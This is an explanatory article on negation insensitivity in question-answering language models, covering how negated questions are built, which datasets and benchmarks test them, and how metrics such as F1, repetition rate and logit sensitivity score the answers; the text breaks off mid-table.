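# Negation insensitivity in question-answering models: why answers fail to change when a question is negated

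## What it means for a model to ignore a negation

Negation insensitivity is a fault in which a question-answering model gives the same answer to a question and its negated version. For example, it answers "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent language models repeated the answer in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

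The fault is easiest to understand in an older system that answered yes-or-no questions about pictures. It first reduced each question to its meaningful words, so "Is the cat on the ground?" and "Is the cat not on the ground?" both became the triple (cat, on, ground), and no later step could tell them apart. *Yin and Yang* (2015), the paper that introduced the system, lists this among the system's weaknesses. Modern models are more puzzling because they receive the whole question, including the "not", and still often answer as if the word were missing.

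### An exact definition

A negation cue is a word or ending that negates, such as "not", "n't" or "never". A question pair is an original question and its negated version, which differ only in the cue. A model is insensitive to negation on a pair when it answers the original question correctly but gives the negated question an answer with the same meaning, which is now wrong. Yoon and colleagues put the two questions to the model separately and keep the rest of the input unchanged, so only the cue can account for a difference between the answers.

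The original answer must be correct because otherwise ignorance would be counted as insensitivity to negation. A model that takes Barcelona for the capital of Spain may well answer "Barcelona" to both questions, and its answer to the negated one is then right. On average, the eight models in the 2026 study answered only 32 to 54% of the original questions correctly, so this condition excluded about half of the pairs, and more for most models, before the negated answers were examined.

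A negation can also appear in the text a model reads, rather than in the question. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) describes a case in which Google Search answered a query about what to do after a seizure with a list that included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The list came from a University of Utah page, which gave these as things *not* to do. The error was dangerous, but the question contained no negation for the system to ignore. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) presents a dataset built around negations in passages, and a model could in principle do badly on it while handling negated questions well.

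A changed answer can also be wrong. Suppose a passage names three ministers who signed a treaty and one who refused. If a model answers "Who signed the treaty?" with one of the signers and "Who didn't sign the treaty?" with another, it has changed its answer, but the second answer is wrong. It might also answer the second question with a year instead of a person. Yoon and colleagues therefore check separately whether a changed answer keeps the answer type, meaning the kind of thing the question asks for, such as a person, a city or a colour. These errors may have quite different causes from repeated answers, and counting them together would make both harder to trace.

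Not all researchers use the word "insensitive" in this sense. *What BERT is not* (2019) applied it to fill-in-the-blank sentences. Given "A robin is not a ...", the language model BERT rated the false completion above the true one in every item. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used a much weaker test for sensitivity. They counted a model as sensitive whenever the negation shifted the balance of its logits, the raw scores it gives candidate words before turning them into probabilities, towards the right word. By that measure, six recent models were sensitive on 95 to 98% of prompts. Yet the wrong word still scored higher on roughly half of the negated prompts, with results such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". So a negation can change a model's scores without changing its answer. The definition above is based on the answer because that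 is the part a user sees.

### Finding the answer in a passage

Much of the early work on negation insensitivity used extractive reading comprehension, in which the model receives a passage with the question and must answer with a span, an unbroken stretch of words copied from the passage. The best-known dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains over 100,000 questions that paid crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. One paragraph describes how precipitation "falls under gravity". For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the correct span is "gravity".

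Every question in the first version of SQuAD had an answer somewhere in its passage. A model could therefore do well by picking the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the passage supported it, as Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) observed in *Know What You Don't Know*. This strategy fails on negated questions. A passage on the history of the telescope will probably name the inventor, and the model may give that name as the answer to "Who didn't invent the telescope?" because it is closely related to that question too.

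SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 unanswerable questions to the SQuAD dataset. The passage does not answer these questions, so the correct response is "no answer". Crowdworkers had to write each one so that the passage still contained a plausible wrong answer. Some made the question unanswerable with a negation. For example, one passage reports that several hospital pharmacies have decided to outsource high-risk preparations, and the question is "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" In a random sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 9 relied on inserting or removing a negation word.

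*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020), an early study of negated questions and much larger than those before it, tested only versions of BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages. In pre-training, a program picks 15% of the word pieces in a large body of text, blanks out most of them, and adjusts the model until it predicts the originals well from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the task, here questions with their answer spans marked. For SQuAD, fine-tuning took about half an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

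The way BERT picks a span shows where a negation could take effect. Question and passage enter as one sequence, and the model turns each word piece i into a list of numbers, T_i. Fine-tuning adds two lists of the same length, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. The score of a span that runs from position i to position j is

score(i, j) = S·T_i + E·T_j

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The span with the highest score wins. To make "no answer" possible, Devlin and colleagues apply the same formula to a special marker at the head of the sequence, whose list of numbers is C:

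score(no answer) = S·C + E·C

The model returns the highest-scoring span only if its score exceeds the no-answer score by more than a threshold, which the developers tune on held-out questions.

Neither formula has a separate term for a "not" in the question. S and E are fixed once training ends, so the "not" can change the answer only by changing the lists T_i and C. The architecture allows this because every word piece can influence every other. Whether it happens depends on what the model learned, and training does little to encourage it when negations in the training set rarely affect the answer.

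### Answering from memory

BERT needs a passage to copy its answer from. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, fine-tuned T5, a model that writes out its answer as text, to answer from the question alone. They compared the task to a closed-book exam, because the model must rely on what it stored during training in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. The largest T5 had about 11 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the smaller of the two standard BERT models.

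Today's large language models are also generative. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from those before it. BERT uses the text on both sides of a token, but it only fills gaps or marks spans. Large language models can answer from what they learned in training or from a passage the user pastes in, and they usually don't need fine-tuning on a particular question set first.

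The correct response to a negated question depends on whether the model is extractive or generative. For an extractive model asked "Who didn't invent the telescope?", the only correct response is often "no answer". A generative model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" can correctly name Paris, Lisbon, Seville or thousands of other cities. Madrid is practically the only wrong city, yet models often answer "Madrid".

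### F1, or scoring by word overlap

Two answers can differ in wording and agree in substance. Exact match, the stricter of the two usual scores, gives credit only when the predicted answer is identical to a reference answer, apart from punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit. As Rajpurkar and colleagues defined it for the original SQuAD, it treats both answers as unordered bags of words and measures their overlap. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, and

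F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Sen and Saffari give the example of a model that answers "Charles III" when the reference answer is "King Charles III". Both predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 1. Two of the three reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 2/3. F1 is (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

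That leniency makes sense for titles and stray words but less sense for negation, because F1 doesn't account for what the words mean. Against the reference "Charles III", the answer "not Charles III" would also score 0.8.

### How few test questions contain a negation

A model that ignores a negation answers the opposite of what the user asked. Weller and colleagues mention queries such as "Where should I not stay in [vacation town]?", for which a model that drops the "not" will recommend places the traveller wants to avoid. The error can do more harm in medicine. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a system misreads negations and tells someone without a peanut allergy that they can safely use epinephrine, an emergency drug, for other conditions.

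A model can ignore negations and still score very well on standard tests. If one question in a hundred depends on a negation, a model that gets every such question wrong loses one percentage point of accuracy.

In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) used an automatic detector to find negation cues in eight widely used datasets. In all but one, a small set of sentences for testing pronouns, 0.8 to 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 22.6 to 29.9% in general English from online reviews, conversations and books. Among questions, the share was 15.8 to 20.2% in that general English, 8.1% in a large collection from the website Quora, and 0.8% in COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects.

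Questions about pictures seem to be an extreme case. *Yin and Yang* reports that less than 0.1% of the yes-or-no questions in a standard training set contained "not" or one of ten contractions such as "isn't". The paper attributes this to people rarely using such sentences. That is hard to accept as a general explanation given the counts for general English, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because Hossain and colleagues' detector also picked up words like "impossible" and "avoid".

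These datasets contain few negations, and most of those don't affect the correct answer. Hossain and colleagues called a negation important if removing it would change the correct answer, and read through the examples by hand. In QNLI, a dataset derived from SQuAD in which the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question, 97.7% of the negations were unimportant. For example, a sentence reporting "no overall increase in weight" when tin and air were heated does not answer the question "In what year did Lavoisier publish his work on combustion?", with or without the "no".

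A respectable average can hide this problem. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, had an F1 score (computed over yes-or-no verdicts, not words) of 0.93 on QNLI examples without negation and 0.91 on those with it. Among the examples with negation, it scored 0.92 where the negation could be ignored and 0.67 where it could not. The exact value of the lower score is unreliable because it is based on only about twenty examples, but the same drop appeared in all five datasets that had both kinds of negation.

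A benchmark can contain many negated questions and still not show whether models ignore negation. In *KMMLU* (2024), a large collection of Korean exam questions, 45% of the humanities and social science questions contain a negation, as do about 20% of those in science and engineering. All five models tested scored at least slightly higher on the negated questions; Google's Gemini Pro got 55% of them right and 49% of the rest. The likely reason is the subject matter. Exam writers tend to use negation in questions about factual knowledge, which are easier for models, and the mathematics questions, the hardest for most models, contain none. Comparing negated questions with different questions therefore mixes up the effect of negation with the difficulty of the subject. Separating the two requires comparing each question with its own negated version.

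## Writing a negated question and settling its correct answer

Testing a model for negation insensitivity requires writing negated questions and deciding which answers to them are correct. The answer key for the original questions makes the second step much easier, because the answer it lists is usually wrong for the negated question.

A question and a candidate answer together make a statement, which is true or false. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" and "Madrid" make "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The encyclopedia article *Questions* describes a similar theory by the philosopher Charles Hamblin, in which a question's meaning is the set of statements that count as its possible answers. Let P(x) be the statement with the candidate x filled in. A correct answer to the original question is an x that makes P(x) true. If the negation covers the whole statement, a correct answer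 to the negated question is an x that makes P(x) false. P(x) cannot be both true and false, so no x correctly answers both questions. A model that answers the original question correctly and repeats that answer for the negated one has therefore made a mistake, and the tester can detect it without knowing any correct answer to the negated question.

### When the answer key misleads

Repeating an answer when the question is negated shows an error only if the original answer was correct. If a model wrongly names Paris as the capital of Spain, "Paris" may be a correct answer when the model is then asked which city is not the capital of Spain.

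Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, found a related flaw in an earlier test from *Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022), in which models fill a gap at the end of a short text. For the text "Maria is a doctor who doesn't like to pad. She does like to ...", any word other than "pad" counted as correct, and the model predicted "follow". But the model still predicted a different word, "teach", when the text said that Maria tries to pad as often as possible, so the negation wasn't why it avoided "pad". Kletz and colleagues kept only the examples in which the model repeats the verb when there is no negation.

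A question can have several true answers, and the correct answers to its negation are the candidates that are not among them. One item in the benchmark of Yoon and colleagues asks models to complete "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is ...", with "association football player" as the reference answer. If Chiesa has also worked as a coach, then "coach" is a wrong way to complete "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ...", even though it differs from the reference answer and has the right answer type. Repeating a correct answer to the original question is therefore always an error, but an answer that differs from the reference is certain to be right only if it has the right type and the original question has only one true answer. For this reason, when Yoon and colleagues drew questions from PhantomWiki, one of their six sources, they kept only those with exactly one distinct answer.

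### Correct answers by type of question

Negating a yes-or-no question in English can leave its correct answer unclear. "Is the cat on the ground?" and "Is the cat not on the ground?" have the same two possible answers, that it is and that it isn't. The negation only affects what "yes" and "no" mean, and English speakers are not consistent about that. In reply to "Is the cat not on the ground?", both "yes" and "no" can mean that it isn't, but "yes" in reply to "Isn't the cat on the ground?" normally means that it is. A tester who contracts "is not" to "isn't" may therefore produce a question to which the original "yes" is still correct. It is safer to ask for a full-sentence answer and compare it with a reference answer such as "The cat is not on the ground".

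A choice between two people is easier to mark. Suppose that in a passage, Anna signed a contract and Ben refused. The answer to "Who signed?" is Anna, and the answer to "Who didn't sign?" is Ben. Both answers are clear because the passage includes what each person did. If it only mentioned that Ben was in the room, answering "Ben" to the second question would be a guess. If both had signed, "Who didn't sign?" would rest on a false presupposition (something that has to be true for the question to have a true answer), and the best response would be "They both signed", which *Questions* classes as a corrective answer. Multiple-choice tests avoid some of these problems by fixing the candidates in advance. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes one such test, NeQA, in which each negated question has one correct and one incorrect option, so a model can get half of them right by guessing.

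An open question can have countless correct answers once it is negated. Someone who asks "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" usually wants the full list, and some theories of questions define the true answer as the complete one, such as "Only Paul and Nina are coming". But nobody could list everything that is not the capital of Spain, so "What is not the capital of Spain?" has to be a request for one example.

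Kletz and colleagues point out that having many correct answers to a negated question can work against a model when the test scores only its top choice. For example, a model might give "Madrid", the wrong answer, a probability of 10% and spread the other 90% over a hundred correct cities, none of them above 5%. Its top choice is "Madrid", although nine tenths of its probability lies on correct answers. Repeating an answer after an open question is negated is still an error, but it doesn't prove that the negation had no effect on the model.

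The last type is a question that the passage no longer answers. "No answer" is the correct response to "Who didn't invent the telescope?" if the passage names only the inventor. If the passage adds that Galileo heard of the invention and built his own, "Galileo" becomes a defensible answer. The tester has to decide whether to treat what the passage doesn't state as false. This is reasonable for PhantomWiki, whose questions concern invented people in small generated worlds, so anyone not identified as Vita Herrera's father-in-law can be assumed not to be. A Wikipedia paragraph is rarely complete enough for that assumption. Sen and Saffari avoided the decision by scoring responses against the original answer and treating a low score as the good result, which detects repetition but doesn't show whether the new response is right.

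### Inserting the cue

Yoon and colleagues had a program write their negated questions by fixed rules. A person writing them by hand can follow the same steps:

1. Find the predicate that asks for the answer. In "Who wrote the novel that won the prize?" this is "wrote", not "won". Some source datasets include a structured version of each question that identifies it. Otherwise the grammar of the sentence has to show which verb belongs to the main clause.
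2. If that predicate already has an auxiliary verb or a form of "be", put "not" next to it, as in "What is not the capital of India?" If it has neither, add "do", "does" or "did" in the matching tense and return the main verb to its base form, so that "influenced" becomes "did not influence".
3. For a contraction, replace the auxiliary with "isn't", "didn't" and so on. "Never" and "by no means" go where "not" would go, but they don't need "do": "Who never influenced ...?" is already grammatical.
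4. Leave everything else alone, including the passage or picture, and compare the two versions word by word.

Adding "not" to a question can force other changes to its wording. "Who influenced the field of work of Vail Thorne?" becomes "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?", which also adds "did" and changes "influenced" to "influence". Yoon and colleagues therefore rewrote the original as "Who did influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?" whenever they paired it with a question negated by "not" or a contraction. The rewritten question is a little stilted, but the two questions differ only in the negation cue.

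Some models change their answers when almost any word is added, so even with a perfectly matched pair, a changed answer may not be a response to the negation. Kletz and colleagues controlled for this in their gap-filling test by adding "very" instead of "not" ("She is very happy to ..."), which should make no difference to the answer. They also used a version with two negations, which makes the original verb a natural choice again. BERT-large appeared to handle negation in the basic test but failed the controls. Testers of question pairs could similarly add a harmless word such as "really" to each original question and check that the answer stays the same.

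### Scope and the word "never"

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) distinguishes between the cue, the negated event and the negation scope. The negated event is the main event or property that the cue denies, and the scope is every part of the sentence whose meaning the negation changes. The proof that the original answer becomes wrong holds only if the scope covers the whole statement P(x).

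If the negation is in the wrong clause, the original answer may still be correct. "Hilary Mantel" correctly answers both "Who wrote a novel that won the Booker Prize?" and "Who wrote a novel that did not win the Booker Prize?", because she wrote novels that won and several that did not. The negation applies only to winning the prize, not to writing the novel. A tester who marked the repeated answer as a failure would penalise the model for a correct answer.

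Other questions allow more than one scope even when the cue is in the right place. One example is "Which minister did not resign because of the scandal?" Suppose one minister resigned over the scandal, another resigned through illness, and a third stayed in office to deal with the scandal. If the negation covers "resign because of the scandal", the minister who fell ill is a correct answer. If it covers only "resign", the question means "Which minister stayed because of the scandal?", and only the third minister is correct. The wording doesn't show which reading the writer meant, so the question is unsuitable for a test.

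"Never" causes a different difficulty because it adds a meaning about time. "What is not the capital of India?" is about the present, so "Kolkata" is a correct answer. "What is never the capital of India?" covers every period, and Kolkata, as Calcutta, was the capital of British India until 1911. The set of correct answers is therefore smaller and open to dispute. "New Delhi" is wrong with either word, so a model that repeats its answer to the un-negated question still makes an error. The problem largely disappears in the past tense, because "never influenced a field" means the same as "did not influence a field".

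### The October 2026 benchmark

Yoon and colleagues applied their rules to parts of six existing datasets. PopQA and RippleEdits test knowledge of facts about the world, and RippleEdits does this with sentences to complete. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds test reasoning about invented people, and GQA and PTR contain questions about pictures. The rules produced four negated versions of each selected question, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", for a total of 126,756 pairs. Yoon and colleagues excluded PhantomWiki's counting questions and any questions whose scope they could not determine reliably.

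Rules can guarantee where a cue goes but not what the resulting question means, so a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged every negated question on its grammar, whether the negation had a single clear reading, and whether it covered the whole original proposition. It rejected 21,708 questions, about 17%, for failing at least one check, which left 105,048. Three of the paper's authors then applied the same checks to a sample of 240 questions, 60 for each cue.

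| Check | Failure rate according to the model judge | Questions on which all three people agreed | Questions on which the people's majority matched the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.0% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| One clear reading | 5.1% | 98.8% | 90.4% |
| Scope over the whole proposition | 16.9% | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Scope was by far the most common reason for rejection, and 84% of the questions that failed on scope contained "never". Since each cue accounts for a quarter of the pairs, the judge must have rejected about 57% of all "never" questions for scope, compared with about 3.5% of the questions with other cues. The reason it gave was usually that "never" adds a meaning about time. This was arguably too strict, since the original answer is still wrong when the question uses "never", but it did little harm. A tester who leaves out "never" avoids most of these disputes but has one fewer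 cue to test.

The checks on scope are less reliable than the percentages suggest. Nearly all the questions passed, so even careless judges would often agree. Two people who each passed 95% of the questions at random would agree on about 90% of them. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.44 among the three people and 0.33 between their majority verdict and the model judge. Yoon and colleagues attribute these low values partly to the high share of passes, which does lower kappa. They blame the people's disagreements about scope largely on "never", but all three agreed on 71% of the "never" questions and 77% of the whole sample, so other cues must also have caused many of the disagreements.

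About two thirds of the benchmark's remaining pairs come from PopQA and PTR, and only 840 come from SynthWorlds, so a score pooled over all pairs would mostly reflect performance on simple facts and the parts of objects in pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna is also one of the eight models that Yoon and colleagues tested, so the way it interprets negation affected which questions it was tested on.

### The objection that the questions are odd

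People who want to know something rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yoon and colleagues instructed the judge not to reject a question merely because it would be unusual in ordinary conversation. But a question's oddness may affect how a reader interprets it, and so what we can conclude when a model repeats its answer after the question is negated.

The objection comes from pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people mean. Listeners generally assume that a speaker is trying to say something relevant, and when the literal meaning seems pointless they look for another one. A cooperative reader of "What is not the capital of Spain?" might take "not" as a slip, perhaps for "now", and answer "Madrid". Gubelmann and Handschuh made a similar case about sentences such as "Birds cannot fly". Earlier researchers had taken a model's preference for "fly" after "Birds cannot" as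 proof that it ignored the negation. But a person looking at ostriches might say exactly that, and the model is given no context to show whether the sentence is about birds in general or about ostriches.

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) conjectured that because negated instructions are rare in the training text, a large model treats the negation word as a grammatical error and continues as if it were absent. They did not test this idea.

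Even if the objection is right, the repeated answers are still wrong, and a user who did mean "not" is still misled. The objection is a reason not to generalize too far from these results, because a model that repeats half its answers on trivia questions nobody would ask might do much better on "Where should I not stay?", where the negation has an obvious purpose. The idea that models treat "not" as a slip would also be easy to test. It is easy to type "not" by accident but very hard to type "by no means" by accident, so a model that is correcting slips should repeat its answer less often after "by no means". Yoon and colleagues have the pairs for this comparison, but their main results combine the four cues.

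One way to answer the objection is to put the negation in a natural context, as Gubelmann and Handschuh did with texts such as "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ...", which give the model all the context it needs to fill the gap. Their best model, a RoBERTa with extra training on Wikipedia sentences, repeated the first sentence's verb in about 8% of cases, compared with about 52% when that sentence was positive. They concluded that this model understands negation and that failures on earlier tests were due to a lack of context rather than a lack of understanding.

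Kletz and colleagues weakened that conclusion by noticing that the positive and negative texts differed in more than the negation. The positive ones said that Jessica "tries to sail as often as possible" and could contain words such as "really". With "really does like to" in the second sentence, BERT-large repeated the verb in 100% of positive texts and 96.3% of negative ones. Without such words, it repeated the verb in 24.6% of positive texts and 3.3% of negative ones. This drop is less impressive than it looks because the model rarely repeated the verb even in positive texts. In their own, properly matched test, only RoBERTa-large behaved roughly as it should, and all four models still often ranked the excluded verb first. Natural context probably explains some but not all of the earlier failures.

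Both studies used old models and gap-filling sentences. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of question pairs, with a short introduction that makes the negated question sensible to ask. Such an introduction would not be hard to write. For example, a quiz host could explain that contestants win a point for naming any city except the right one, and then ask what is not the capital of Spain. CONDAQA has natural passages, but its questions depend on negation in the passage rather than in the question.

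Another reply is to state the task so plainly that no reader could mistake the negation for a slip. Jang and colleagues came close to this in 2022, when they gave models multiple-choice tasks from nine datasets with instructions such as "What is an incorrect answer to the following question?" Larger versions of GPT-3 did better on the original instructions and worse on the negated ones, so the average of the two stayed near 50%. With two options, a model that ignored the change of instruction would also average 50%. For example, if it picked the correct option 80% of the time under both instructions, it would score 80% on the original version and 20% on the negated one.

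The models of 2022 still failed when given a more explicit instruction, which is evidence against the objection but doesn't rule it out. "Incorrect" is only two letters away from "correct", so a reader inclined to correct slips could also read it as "correct". An instruction that also explained why someone wants a wrong answer would be a better test. Yoon and colleagues constructed an instruction-based version of their questions but removed it from the final benchmark.

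The most direct reply would be to ask people the same questions. If attentive adults also said "Madrid" a third of the time, the question would be largely at fault. The closest baseline comes from Jang and colleagues, who gave three 13-year-olds 100 examples from each of three datasets, half with the original instruction and half with the negated one. Even the best method for improving the models scored an average of 31.3 percentage points below the children. Three children are a small sample, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows that people without special training could understand the negated instructions.

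But those were instructions to choose a wrong option, not questions containing "not". Sen and Saffari reported no human scores on their negated questions. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, people judged whether the questions were valid and whether the models had repeated their answers, but they already knew the subject was negation. A fair baseline would come from giving people a few negated questions mixed in with ordinary ones, without telling them what to look for. Until someone measures this, a high repetition rate is good evidence that a model gives wrong answers to negated questions, but weaker evidence that it does worse on them than people would.

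## Scoring the answers to a pair of questions

A tester can compare the two answers to a question pair in several ways, and the same model can look much better under one than another. The clearest method sorts the pairs by whether and how the answer changed. Others compare the wording of the answers or the scores the model used to choose them.

### Sorting the pairs in three steps

Yoon and colleagues apply three checks in sequence, each only to the pairs that remain after the previous one. Let N be the number of pairs and C the number whose original question the model answers correctly. Among those C pairs, let R be the number in which the negated question gets the same answer, and T the number in which the answer changes but keeps the right answer type. Then

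original accuracy = C / N

repetition rate = R / C

answer change rate = 1 − R / C

type preservation rate = T / (C − R)

In an invented example, a tester gives a model 200 pairs of questions, and the model answers 150 of the original questions correctly. When those 150 questions are negated, the model repeats its answer 60 times and gives a true alternative 75 times. In 5 cases it gives a different answer that is also true of the original question, and in 10 cases it gives nothing that fits, such as a year in reply to "who".

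| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| Repetition rate | 60 / 150 | 40% |
| Answer change rate | 90 / 150 | 60% |
| Type preservation rate | (75 + 5) / 90 | 89% |
| Strict correctness | 75 / 150 | 50% |

Strict correctness, which is not one of the three published measures, is the share of the 150 pairs in which the answer to the negated question has the right type and is true. It is lower than expected from the other figures because of the five odd cases, in which the original question has more than one true answer. The new answers in these cases are wrong but pass every check, because Yoon and colleagues tell their judge to ignore factual truth when it assesses the type. Multiplying the answer change rate by the type preservation rate gives 53% here, slightly more than the 50% that are correct. The gap would be wider in a dataset where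 many questions have several true answers. Measuring strict correctness requires a complete list of those answers, which few datasets have.

A repetition rate from 150 pairs is also only an estimate. The usual 95% interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 150) = 0.40 ± 0.08,

or about 32 to 48%. A second model that repeated 45% of its answers on a similar test would not be clearly worse. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and they are not if the tester negates each question with four different cues. If the 150 pairs came from about 38 questions, and the model always treated the four versions alike, the interval would be about 24 to 56%. Yoon and colleagues avoid this mistake by resampling whole questions when they calculate their intervals.

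Repetition rates are also hard to compare between models, because each model's rate covers only the pairs whose original question it answered correctly. A more knowledgeable model's rate therefore includes obscure questions that a weaker model's rate leaves out. The fairest comparison uses only the pairs whose original question both models answered correctly, although this leaves fewer pairs.

The averaging method also affects the scores. Yoon and colleagues weight their six source datasets equally, so SynthWorlds makes up a sixth of a model's average with only 0.8% of the pairs. The averages for their two text-only models leave out the picture questions and cover only four datasets, so they are not strictly comparable with the other models' averages.

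### Word overlap with the original answer

A simpler measure comes from Sen and Saffari, who scored the answers to negated questions against the original answer key and so wanted a low score:

negated F1 = average of F1(answer to the negated question, original reference answer)

The attraction is that the tester can use the standard scoring program and needs neither a judge nor a new answer key.

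A negated F1 of 42 is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model did on the original questions. Sen and Saffari write that most of their models returned the original answer 48 to 94% of the time, and these percentages match the negated F1 divided by the original F1. An adjustment like this is needed because even a model that repeated every answer would not score 100. It would get some of the original questions wrong and word some correct answers differently from the reference. People also word answers differently. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's SQuAD answers against those of others, the average F1 was 86.8.

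The quotient is still not a repetition rate, because its numerator includes questions that the model first got wrong. Assume that every answer from the invented model either matches the reference exactly or shares no word with it. The model's original F1 is 75. Suppose that it gives the reference answer to the negated versions of 10 of the 50 questions it first got wrong. With the 60 repetitions, that makes 70 matches out of 200, so the negated F1 is 35. The quotient is 35 / 75, or 47%, while the true repetition rate is 40%.

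Unanswerable questions also distort the measure. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the scoring rule of QuAC, a dataset of questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles. If at least half of a question's reference answers say that the passage cannot answer it, a model gets credit only for abstaining. A model that abstains on both the original and such a negated question therefore gets full marks on the negated one, but this test counts the unchanged answer as a failure, even though the passage may well answer neither question. The simplest solution is to leave out pairs whose original question is unanswerable.

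F1 also works poorly for models that explain their answers. "Paris, because Madrid is the capital" is a correct reply to "What is not the capital of Spain?", but it shares a word with the reference answer "Madrid". The tester can ask the model to put its final answer after a fixed label, then score only the text after the label.

### Comparing the model's rankings

A model that fills a gap in a sentence ranks every word in its vocabulary, so a tester can compare the full rankings for a sentence and its negation as well as the top-ranked words. Kassner and Schütze (2019) made both comparisons in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, using pairs such as "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..."

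The overlap of first-ranked predictions is the share of pairs in which the same word comes top both times. It resembles the repetition rate but covers all pairs, including those in which the original prediction was wrong. The rank correlation takes in the whole list. If d is the difference between a word's two positions and n is the number of words, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d² over all words) / (n × (n² − 1)).

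The result is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A high value suggests that the negation had little effect.

Kassner and Schütze found that the two measures agreed very well, but there are exceptions. For sentences about birthplaces, the smaller BERT's word rankings for a sentence and its negation had an average correlation of 0.89, although the top word stayed the same in only 11% of pairs. The likely reason is that thousands of words, such as "purple", are bad ways to complete "She was born in ..." with or without a "not", which keeps the correlation high even when the answer changes.

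A reviewer of the paper also doubted that a high correlation was meaningful. In reply, Kassner and Schütze measured the correlation for pairs of sentences that should have different answers, such as "Einstein born in ..." and "Newton born in ..." In all but two groups of sentences, these correlations were significantly lower than those between a sentence and its negation. Changing the person usually altered the ranking more than adding "not" did. The correlation is therefore useful as a relative measure, but there is no obvious value below which we can say a model has understood the negation.

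A change in the top word is not necessarily a success either. After "The capital of X is not", some models ranked "listed", "known" and "mentioned" highest. Kassner and Schütze count these as correct because people write such sentences, but a tester who wanted another city's name would mark them as the wrong type of answer. The format also gives the model no way to decline to answer. The model's probability for the top word was generally somewhat lower after a negation, but no single threshold separated valid answers from invalid ones.

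### Accuracy on negated questions

Accuracy on negated questions is the share of them that the model answers correctly. It is easy to calculate when the test supplies the possible answers. Zhou and colleagues assign two words to each pair: y₊, which correctly completes the original prompt, and y₋, which correctly completes the negated one. They count the model as correct on the negated prompt when

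logit(y₋) > logit(y₊).

This comparison ignores every other word, so the model can pass even if it would have written a third word that makes no sense. The result also depends on which two words are chosen. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several suitable words on each side, the accuracy of all six models on negated prompts rose by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Accuracy on negated questions needs to be read alongside accuracy on the originals. As with the negated instructions of Jang and colleagues, a model that ignored the negation and got 95% of the originals right would get only 5% of the negated prompts right. A score near 50% is therefore poor, but too high for a model that ignores the negation every time. A model can also score low because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

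### Sensitivity, and how a sensitive model can still be wrong

Sensitivity, the much weaker test that Zhou and colleagues also used, is the share of pairs in which

logit(y₋) − logit(y₊) is greater for the negated prompt than for the original.

A pair can count as sensitive even when the model gives the same answer to both questions. For example, a model might give "bird" a logit of 12 and "dog" a logit of 7 for "An animal that can fly is a ...", then give "bird" 10 and "dog" 9 for "An animal that cannot fly is a ...". The logit for "dog" minus the logit for "bird" rises from −5 to −1, so the pair counts as sensitive, but the model still answers "bird" because "bird" has the higher logit.

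In this example, the negation reduces the difference between the two logits from 5 to 1, so "bird" goes from about 148 (e⁵) times as probable as the other word to about 2.7 times as probable, but the answer doesn't change. Sensitivity can detect such hidden effects, but it doesn't measure their size. A shift of 0.01 would count just as much as this one, and a model whose logits moved at random would be sensitive on about half of the pairs.

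To rule out chance, Zhou and colleagues recalculated the average shift 500 times for each model, each time replacing the two answer words in every pair with arbitrary words. None of these random choices produced an average shift as large as the one from the real answer words. The measure requires access to the logits, so it is mainly useful for models whose weights anyone can download.

### Adding a harmless word

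Adding "really" to the original questions and counting the answers that change gives a baseline for the changes after negation. In the invented example, if "really" changed 12 of the 150 correct answers (8%), then perhaps about 12 of the 90 changes after negation would be reactions to an extra word and not to its meaning.

Sen and Saffari ran this test in 2020, though not specifically as a control for negation. They inserted "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb, as in "Who really was the Norse leader?", and measured F1 against the unchanged answer key. They tested each of their five BERT models on questions from the dataset used to fine-tune it.

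| Dataset | F1 on original questions | F1 with a filler word | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
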